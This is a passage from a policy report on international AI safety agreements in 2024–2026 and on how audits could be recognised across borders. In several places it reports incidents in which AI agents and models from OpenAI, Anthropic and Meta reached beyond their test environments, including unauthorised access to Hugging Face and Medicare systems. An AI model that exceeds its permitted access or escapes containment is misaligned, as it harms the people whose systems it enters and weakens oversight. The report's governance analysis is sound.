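| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | Agree shared thresholds for severe risks | Anyone can see whether thresholds exist | February 2025 | Nothing |
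| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | 58 countries, plus organisations | Open and ethical AI | Nobody | None | Nothing |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Dozens of states | Voluntary cooperation on trustworthy, widely available AI | Nobody | None | Nothing |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies that choose to report | Answer common questions about managing risk | Readers can compare answers, but nobody verifies them | None | Nothing |
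| Council of Europe convention, opened September 2024 | States that join | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A conference of member states reviews reports | Once in force for that state | Diplomatic pressure and national remedies |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue, August 2025 | UN General Assembly | Assess evidence and hold talks | No duties to check | Yearly | Not applicable |
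| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | 22 leaders at first | Press for testing, shared incident reports and perhaps a new institution | Nobody | None | Nothing |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Six companies and President Trump | Four layers of control and audit | An external auditor or evaluator | None reported | No legal penalty |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Two governments | Talks and a channel for incidents | Only each other | Next talks by November 2026; none for the channel | Nothing specified |
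| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six states, ten companies and four civil society groups at first | Common evaluations, public results, incident warnings and ways to halt models | Independent experts can examine models | None | No sanctions |

The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty among these agreements. Compliance with the others is voluntary unless a separate law makes the commitments binding.

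### The summits and the missing thresholds

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which recognised that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, but they promised little beyond further cooperation.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced more concrete commitments. Companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris, and to say at what level a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Ministers from 27 states and the EU promised to work on thresholds that would apply across companies and borders. Shared thresholds could have let auditors in different countries test models against the same limits.

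According to TVC News, governments and companies had agreed to define these "red lines" in Paris, but the summit "went the other way". The host, President Macron, announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against "excessive regulation". According to the Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*, 58 countries signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government cited the national interest and complained that the text was too vague on global governance and national security. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

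The Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration* lists 73 signatories, including countries, international bodies, research institutes and a few others. It requires little of them, which makes it easier to gather so many. The United States did not sign it, but joined the declaration made in New Delhi a year later, which was also voluntary and concentrated on spreading AI's benefits.

Governments never agreed on shared thresholds, so each company set its own. In September 2026 the Call for Control still proposed an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", without naming a threshold. Governments failed to agree partly for political reasons and partly because the science of measurement was not ready.

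### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

By late 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues could assess. Sixteen companies had signed at Seoul and a few more joined later, so at least four signatories had published nothing comparable months after the deadline.

Studies by Ziosi and colleagues and by the Future of Life Institute showed that the frameworks were uneven. A company can therefore publish a framework, as it promised, and still give outsiders little idea of when it would stop.

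All of these studies examine what companies publish. The promise to halt was the most important one made in Seoul, and it remains the least tested. None of the studies can establish whether a company would keep it, because the company decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold and usually holds the evidence.

### The G7, the Council of Europe and the UN

The G7's Hiroshima process began under Japan's presidency in 2023. Under its reporting framework, companies answer the same questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but a company that exaggerates faces no penalty.

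G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026 and, in their declaration, praised a revised version of the framework and said that many more companies were taking part. They also wanted to make different methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare, with help from the OECD and members of the evaluation network. Comparable methods would make mutual recognition easier.

The Council of Europe convention binds the states that ratify it, but it contains no thresholds or tests for frontier models because its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States may exempt activities that protect their national security. They can also either apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies through other measures.

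In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, neither of which can give orders to governments or developers. The panel's 40 experts summarise evidence, and the dialogue brings together all member states, including those that the summits of rich countries tend to leave out.

### The Call for Control

After the July breach at Hugging Face, the leaders of Norway and Finland gathered support for a short statement on frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had 22 signatories on 21 September. They were the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries (two were from Finland), including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The statement remains open to new signatories.

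The signatories call for action by three groups:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people who have enough access.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards and enable verification.

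These are requests more than promises, since no leader commits to pass a law, fund an institute or act by a certain date. It is also odd to ask companies for "mandatory" tests, because a test is mandatory only if someone else can require it. The 20 governments could require tests at home, but few of them have a frontier developer under their jurisdiction.

The breach that prompted the statement happened during a test, so testing before deployment would not have prevented it. The demand for shared incident reports is more relevant. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, is on the list dated 21 September, and his office had learned of the Medicare breach only two days earlier.

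The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea are missing from the September list. Only five of the evaluation network's ten members are on it: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The signatories therefore have political weight but little direct control over the companies they address.

### The White House Accord

Eight days later President Trump and six companies signed a two-page text that has the opposite strengths. The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which between them build most of the leading American models and the chips that train them. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control that companies should establish:

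- controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour during both training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The structure resembles the one banks and listed companies use for financial risk. It addresses a failure at OpenAI, the gap between staff and leaders before the July breach. A board committee in direct contact with the auditor would have had a better chance of learning what the staff had seen.

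The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. This commitment covers training, so it also applies to internal research models. By the time of the agreement, three of the six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The main gap in the reported terms is the audit. They do not specify what criteria the auditor should use, how much access it should have or whether the public will learn the result. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards, but they would then write the criteria for their own audits.

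The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, although the signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. The one indirect route to enforcement is California's SB 53, under which the state could penalise a company that writes the four layers into its published safety framework and then abandons them.

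### The US–China dialogue

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, but no Chinese company signed the White House Accord. The only new arrangement that includes the Chinese government is a formal bilateral agreement with the United States. Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and the agreement came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington a few days later.

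ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' wording. Both versions include a dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text keeps "AI". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

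The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither has defined what counts as an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say what information the two sides would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to a website in either country would qualify. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also interviewed, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent did to a Chinese health portal what OpenAI's agent did to Medicare, the United States would have to tell China under Triolo's standard but probably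 not under Chan's.

Governments also cannot warn each other about incidents they have not heard about. Triolo thinks both countries would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then assign technical staff to the channel. In the United States, this reporting duty so far exists in state law, and companies report to state offices. Even a perfect hotline would have carried no warning during the four days OpenAI took to recognise that the agents in the Hugging Face breach were its own.

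Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads the American side, also expects the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. This exchange may prove more valuable than the hotline if it happens, because American and Chinese testers who knew each other's methods could at least interpret each other's results. Exchanging methods would not oblige either side to reveal its results, however.

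Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, rather than for AI specifically. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

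The two leaders' understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI is an even weaker commitment. Bessent announced it in a television interview, and no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have yet to decide which operations it covers or how much human involvement is enough.

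The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網. By early December, no outcome had been widely reported. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He still saw some value in talks that help each government understand the risks and build confidence.

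### The Paris Call for AI safety and security

On 9 November Macron brought governments, companies and researchers together again, partly by video. Reports disagree about who signed the resulting Paris Call, mainly because more people attended than signed. The clearest list comes from the Canadian prime minister's office, which Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) reproduces:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
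- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- **Civil society:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

Global News also names Japan as an endorser. The prime ministers of Japan and Britain and the US Treasury secretary attended, but none of their countries is on the Canadian list. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the Japanese prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. It counts seven companies, the same number that the French presidency said took part in the meeting. The Call is open to new signatories, so these counts could change.

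The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color describes the commitments in full, based on the French presidency's statement. Governments, developers and researchers promised to create a common framework for evaluating advanced models, using the work of the evaluation network. The framework would focus particularly on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in one public repository. They also promised earlier warnings of serious incidents and will study whether they need a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

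Developers agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, strengthen internal oversight, and build ways to interrupt a model's operation. The last commitment goes beyond the American state laws, which don't require developers to be able to shut a model down, as the vetoed SB 1047 would have.

Governments, in turn, said they would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Both commitments would fill gaps that the Medicare breach exposed. A French or Canadian channel could receive a warning from an OpenAI employee, but it could not by itself stop the company from firing that employee.

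The French statement includes no timetable or sanctions. BetaKit notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Of the evaluation network's ten members, only Canada and France appear as states on the first list of signatories, so the signatories rely on a network whose members have mostly promised them nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the Paris Call and the White House Accord. An outsider could reasonably expect more of these two than of anyone else, namely an external audit and published results that other countries can compare.

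### Whether voluntary declarations change anything

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content of the Paris Call, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work", because voluntary standards had not worked before. There is considerable evidence for his view. Ministers missed their own deadline for shared thresholds, and nobody was penalised. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all signed the Seoul commitments before their models escaped from tests.

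The summits have had some effect on what companies and governments do. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their safety frameworks in the days before the Paris summit of February 2025, most likely to meet the deadline set at Seoul. The Seoul pledge probably had less influence on Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already published theirs in 2023. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the evaluation network grew out of an agreement at Seoul. The institutes have since tested models before release and compared methods across borders.

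The institutes' strength still depends on national budgets, and a government can sign every declaration on the list without giving its institute enough money to do much testing. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American institute's funding at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

The largest effect came later, when the California and New York legislatures made the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul compulsory for large developers. Lawmakers met little resistance, partly because the companies had already said they would write such documents. A voluntary promise can therefore matter if someone later makes it binding. It can also do harm if governments treat it as a reason not to legislate, and Trump argued that companies should police themselves when he presented the Accord.

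A deadline helped the companies deliver on their pledge, but the ministers also had a deadline and did not deliver on theirs. The difference is probably that each company could write a framework alone, while a shared threshold needed 28 parties to agree on a hard technical question. If so, the parts of the autumn texts most likely to happen are those that one signatory can deliver alone and outsiders can see. For example, Google or Meta could name its external auditor and board committee now, and OpenAI could publish evaluation results in a fixed format before anyone builds the common repository. A common evaluation framework and a working US–China channel would be more valuable, but they could easily fail as the thresholds did unless somebody sets a deadline and takes charge.

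### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain intends to take on that role in 2027, when it presides over the G20. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and said its purpose was to keep humans in control of AI.

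The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi are expected to meet again. Burnham hopes to conclude the compact at a summit in Manchester, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27–28 November 2027.

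Burnham's urgency comes from a letter in which the institute told him that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the institute as calling it "highly uncertain" how far this will go. If development accelerates, an agreement a year away could come after the models it was meant to cover.

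The G20 includes both the United States and China, while neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call has both. But the G20 normally works by consensus, and Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". A compact that looked like regulation would probably fail. One on incident reports and independent checks has better prospects, because the United States has already endorsed most of what it would require, in the Accord and in talks with China. Such an agreement would be modest and set no common threshold, but it could give the evaluation network a firmer mandate.

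The British government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), and some members of Parliament are pressing for stronger domestic oversight. The government's order is doubtful, because the Seoul commitments gained legal force when individual legislatures acted without waiting for everyone else. Until Britain has its own law, its institute will keep testing frontier models only on terms that the developers accept.

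## How an agreement could make standards valid across borders

No AI agreement that governments have signed obliges a country to accept another country's audit of a frontier developer. Governments could change this by writing the same international standard into their laws, recognising each other's auditors, declaring each other's rules equivalent, or letting an international body certify whole countries.

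### What recognition saves

Suppose ten countries each demand a $5 million audit of the same developer. The developer pays $50 million for ten teams to ask much the same questions. If the countries accept a single audit and each spends $0.2 million reviewing the report, the total cost is

5 + 10 × 0.2 = $7 million

The reviews could be far more thorough and still save money, because ten separate audits are cheaper only if each review costs more than $4.5 million.

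The $43 million would matter little to a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. The saving in auditors' time matters more. If an audit occupies 15 specialists for six months, ten countries that each audit the same five developers every year would need 375 person-years of work annually, and the field has only a few hundred full-time evaluators. Auditing each developer once a year would take 37.5 person-years, plus the time for reviews.

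### The same standard in every law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules already push governments towards shared standards. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product should base its rule on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the rule's purpose. If the rule follows the standard and serves a legitimate aim such as safety, the WTO presumes that it does not obstruct trade unnecessarily, and a country that objects has to prove otherwise.

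Suppose SC 42 published a standard on how to justify a capability threshold, and Brazil, Canada and Japan each wrote it into law. A developer could then prepare one set of documents for all three. Each regulator would still decide for itself whether the developer had complied, so this route would remove conflicting rules but not duplicate audits.

The WTO counts a standard as international only if the body behind it is open to all WTO members. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, its Appellate Body rejected a standard from an organisation that countries could join only by invitation. Signatories of the Paris Call have agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Standards written by these signatories alone, or by the ten members of the evaluation network, might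 be finished faster than formal ones, but they would probably not get the legal protection that WTO rules give international standards until a body like ISO adopted them.

The agreement also covers goods, while a model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service, and the WTO's rules on standards for services are weaker. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, concede that it is debatable whether international trade law applies to AI at all, but argue that restrictions on unsafe AI would be lawful if it does. Such a restriction might have to pass a "necessity test" with four parts:

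- how important the public interest is
- how much the measure contributes to it
- how far the measure restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

A ban on models from countries without adequate safety rules would easily meet the first part. The second is harder to meet if people can download the model. Under the fourth, an exporting country could argue that the importer should test the model itself instead of rejecting everything from that country. Trager and colleagues think trade restrictions would probably pass if they followed agreed international standards and reduced the risk. Governments can also invoke the trade treaties' exceptions for essential security interests.

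### Accepting another country's auditor

Governments can avoid duplicate audits by recognising each other's auditors, which takes four steps:

1. **They agree what makes an auditor competent.** General rules already exist: ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection bodies and ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems.
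2. **Each country's accreditation body assesses its own auditors.** It reads their procedures, checks their staff's qualifications and watches them carry out an audit.
3. **Accreditation bodies assess each other.** They use ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, and then treat each other's accreditations as equally reliable. Two organisations have long run these arrangements, ILAC for laboratories and the International Accreditation Forum for certifiers, and they planned to merge in 2026.
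4. **Governments agree to accept the reports.** Accreditation bodies cannot do this for them. A regulator may trust a foreign laboratory's accreditation and still have no legal power to use its results.

A recognition agreement for frontier AI would first need agreed criteria for accrediting auditors. Accreditation bodies have no such criteria for judging whether an auditor can uncover a model's hacking ability or detect a hidden training run. The agreement would also have to set a minimum assurance level, because otherwise a three-week review and a year-long investigation would both count as "an audit".

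In most agreements of this kind, the auditor checks the exporter against the importing country's rules, so the countries do not need identical laws. An accredited auditor in San Francisco could assess OpenAI against the EU's Code, and the AI Office could accept the report without treating California's law as a substitute for the EU's.

Experience with such agreements is mixed. The EU and the United States signed one in 1998 that covered six sectors. The part on electrical safety broke down because the American workplace-safety regulator would not rely on European authorities to approve the laboratories. The part on medicine factories worked only after each side had examined the other's inspectors. The US Food and Drug Administration assessed the EU's national inspectorates one at a time and finished in July 2019, two decades after the agreement. An agreement on frontier AI would have to work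 much sooner, although there are far fewer developers and regulators to assess.

### Relying on the weakest auditor

If every country accepts every accredited auditor, a developer can choose the most lenient one.

Suppose a developer has a serious fault in its safeguards. A strict auditor has a 10% chance of missing it, and the laxest accredited auditor has a 60% chance. If the developer hires the lax auditor, there is a 60% chance that all ten countries relying on the audit will approve a faulty company. If each country's reviewer has an independent 5% chance of spotting the bad audit, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The reviews therefore reduce the chance that nobody finds the fault only from 60% to about 36%.

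The countries could spend part of their savings on a second audit by a strict auditor that they choose. This would raise the total cost from $7 million to $12 million, still less than a quarter of the original $50 million. If the two auditors' mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss the fault is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%, even if the reviewers notice nothing. Mistakes are rarely fully independent, since auditors learn the same methods, but the second audit still seems well worth the money. Stopping developers from choosing their own auditor would cost even less.

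Aviation had a failure of this kind with the Boeing 737 MAX. Regulators around the world relied heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when they approved the aircraft, and the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Two crashes killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, China and then Europe grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, and the European regulator insisted on its own review before letting it fly again. Few other regulators had looked closely at the aircraft before the crashes, probably because the FAA was among the most respected regulators in the world.

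Certification can fail even when the auditor is not lax. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) describes two common problems: a certificate may not reflect what the organisation does in practice, and a programme may not achieve its goals. Mutual recognition spreads both problems to every participating country. An agreement should therefore let a country suspend recognition quickly, as aviation regulators did in 2019, without leaving the agreement.

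### Declaring another country's rules equivalent

Under equivalence, a country decides that a foreign law achieves the same result as its own, even if the wording and procedures differ. It first states the outcomes it wants, compares the foreign law with them and checks that the foreign regulator enforces the law. It then declares the law equivalent and reviews that decision from time to time. It can do this without a treaty and without getting anything in return.

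The EU could do this one duty at a time. It might accept a framework published under California's SB 53 as meeting part of the Code's requirements, since the two overlap. But it could hardly treat all of SB 53 as equivalent, because the law has no general rule requiring developers to hold back models whose risks they find unacceptable.

Equivalence is also easy to lose. The EU has declared three times that American arrangements protect Europeans' personal data well enough. Its highest court struck down the first two decisions, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance law. Companies that had relied on them had to find another legal basis for transferring data. A developer would face the same risk if its approval in Europe depended on an American law that Congress could override.

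### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues want an international body to judge governments instead of companies. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would work as follows:

1. States agree minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its law and enforces them through its own regulator.
3. The IAIO checks whether the law meets the standards and whether the regulator can enforce it. If so, it certifies the country.
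4. Certified countries refuse imports of products that involve AI from uncertified ones.
5. They can also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

Trager and colleagues suggest that the standards could, for example, require licences to develop and deploy models above a compute threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, as well as licences for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A company without a licence could not rent computing power from a licensed data centre. They expected regulators to adjust the compute threshold over time. Regulators would now need to raise it, because 10^24 FLOP is a hundredth of California's threshold and would cover many models well behind the frontier.

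This design keeps international inspectors out of companies, because the national regulator sees the trade secrets and the IAIO mainly examines the regulator. Setting standards could still expose some secrets, since the IAIO might need to know about the latest training methods to write a good rule. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, which persuaded governments to share intelligence by limiting access to a few staff, making them sign confidentiality agreements and punishing leaks. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining its technical basis, though others would then have less reason to adopt it.

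The proposed ban on importing goods whose supply chains involve uncertified AI is the hardest part to enforce. Taken literally, it would apply to a kettle if the manufacturer had designed its handle with a model from an uncertified country, and customs officers would have no way to detect this. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. The ban would be more practical if it covered only access to the models, through cloud providers and app stores, and not anything made with them.

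### Lessons from aviation, money laundering and banking

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines, airports and aircraft. It can report a "significant safety concern" but cannot ground airlines, a decision that other states make. The US Federal Aviation Administration does its own assessments of other countries against ICAO's standards, and can bar airlines from operating in the United States if their country fails. Chinese law recognises foreign aircraft certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards.

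Trager and colleagues note that aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. This is weak evidence that ICAO's audits work, because they became compulsory only in 1999 and much of the improvement must have come from better aircraft. There is more direct evidence from the Kyrgyz Republic, which ICAO audited in 2016. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States then helped train the country's staff, and it resolved the safety concern.

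An AI agreement should follow ICAO in auditing regulators and leaving the consequences to individual states. An auditor of the EU's AI Office would ask whether the office can evaluate a frontier model itself or only send questions to the developer. In California, the auditor would ask whether anyone at the Office of Emergency Services can judge the summaries that developers file.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering. Countries review each other, and the FATF publishes "grey" and "black" lists of those with weak controls. These lists matter because they make banks wary of doing business in the listed countries. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012.

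The rise is impressive, but a country can pass a law against money laundering without catching any launderers. The FATF therefore also rates countries on 11 practical outcomes, although Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is inherently hard to tell whether money laundering has decreased. An AI agreement should also score laws and results separately. A government that requires incident reports but has never received one might score well on its laws and badly on its results.

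In banking, a small group of countries wrote standards that most of the world adopted. Central bankers from the Group of Ten countries set up the Basel Committee in 1974. Its 1988 agreement set a minimum capital level for international banks of 8% of their risk-weighted assets. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard, although the Committee has no legal power over any of them. They did so partly because investors and foreign regulators treated it as a sign of a sound banking system.

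By 2019 all of Basel's members had laws in force that implemented the main capital requirements of the post-2008 agreement. Peer reviewers were also willing to criticise powerful members. In 2014 they graded the EU's version of the rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The EU kept one of the main exemptions they had criticised, and the Committee had no power to stop it.

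A different Basel exercise is more useful for AI. In 2013 the Committee asked 32 large banks to calculate the risk of the same hypothetical assets with their own models. Although all the banks were applying the same standard, a bank with a typical capital ratio of 10% could have reported anything from about 8% to 12%, depending on whose model it used. Before countries rely on each other's AI evaluations, they should give every accredited tester the same reference AI model, compare the scores, and find out why they differ.

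### Who should lead

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that could write the shared standards, each with a different part for the government institutes. It rates them on how quickly they could respond to new developments, how legitimate other countries would find them, and how much expertise they have:

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
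|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries that signed the Seoul Declaration in 2024, and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the others | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work |

The "high" rating for the Seoul group's speed now looks too generous. Ministers from these countries and others promised shared thresholds by February 2025 and never produced them. Agreement between like-minded governments is also less stable than the paper assumed. In October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block that had stopped American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A decision in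 Washington had been enough to cut off one of the world's most experienced testers from unreleased models.

The paper suggests using each of the three groups for different standards. The Seoul group could write a testing standard and submit it to SC 42, which would also solve the WTO problem. But most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff. Under ISO's rules, they could only advise their country's official representative or nominate an expert.

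Belfield prefers a body modelled on the IAEA that would monitor companies and data centres directly, and describes how governments could build it in five phases:

1. The institutes test a generation of frontier models.
2. They share data and agree on methods.
3. Governments use the AI summits to agree common safeguards.
4. Monitoring begins, first by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, and later through remote technical checks.
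5. Inspectors run trial audits of data centres.

The institutes have completed the first phase, and the evaluation network has started the second. Governments are stuck on the third. The fourth can proceed without them, because comparing companies' documents with their promises needs no treaty and researchers already do it.

Critics say that governments do not agree on the danger as they did with nuclear weapons, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield replies that evaluations will supply the missing evidence of danger, that training needs huge physical data centres, and that most assessments consider the IAEA a success. The IAEA's safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the agency now has 178 member states. The reply about data centres is the weakest because it depends on frontier training remaining enormous, and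 Belfield accepts that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would undermine it.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, also compared the institution that he and other leaders proposed in the Call for Control to the IAEA, Anews reports. The Call creates no UN agency, so governments would still have to negotiate the institution's powers (Hindustan Times, 2026). At a summit in Barbados in November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the proposal.

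The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a single framework agreement with annexes. This could suit AI because governments can make annexes easier to amend than the main text, which is why ICAO's technical standards are annexes to its founding treaty. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) is more cautious, arguing that no existing institution can simply be copied and that the UN's ability to regulate is limited because a few companies, mainly American ones, have most of the expertise and computing power.

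In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower proposal. According to CNA, they want an international body to set standards for containing models that are good at hacking and to keep a register of serious security incidents. They also want developers to keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, did not sign and has blamed the recent incidents on poor engineering. His view is compatible with the proposal, since containment standards are meant to prevent poor engineering.

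The scientists' body looks like the best place to start. It addresses the failures that happened in 2026, and governments could set it up without first agreeing on what level of danger from a model is unacceptable. An inspector can check whether a test computer has an internet connection much more easily than whether a model could help build a weapon.

### Why a state would join or stay out

Trager and colleagues rely mainly on the threat of losing trade. Suppose a country's companies sell $10 billion of AI products abroad each year, and meeting the international standards would cost them $3 billion. If members of the agreement buy 20% of these exports, staying out costs $2 billion, so the country stays out. It joins if members buy 50%, because staying out then costs $5 billion. The two costs are equal when members buy 30%.

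The same calculation can also lead countries to leave. If a market that takes 25% of the country's exports leaves the agreement, the remaining members buy only 25%, and the country saves money by leaving too. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could set off a chain of exits.

Trager and colleagues propose making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally, punishing a violator takes political effort, and each government hopes that another will do it. Under this rule, every certified country would already have the restrictions in its law, so the effort would fall on anyone who wanted to spare the violator. They report that a similar requirement has worked well in some parts of shipping regulation.

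President Macron proposed a version of this threat in a video message to the Barbados summit, saying that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can enter a market. He counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories, so the Call has gained support since its launch. But its principles are too general for a customs authority or a court to apply, so governments would first need to turn them into requirements that an auditor can check.

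Countries also depend more on American frontier models than on any one foreign airline. A country that bars an airline can usually find another to fly the route, but barring American frontier models would mean losing most of the best models in the world, and the country's own companies would be among the first to complain. The threat of exclusion is therefore credible only if a large group of countries makes it together, or if it applies to a single company or model at a time. For now, lower audit costs may persuade more governments to join an agreement than the threat of exclusion would.

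### American, Chinese and developing-country objections

The Trump administration objects to international control in principle and doubts that anyone could check whether China was complying. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes an older American concern that China tries to manipulate international organisations and skew their standards in its favour.

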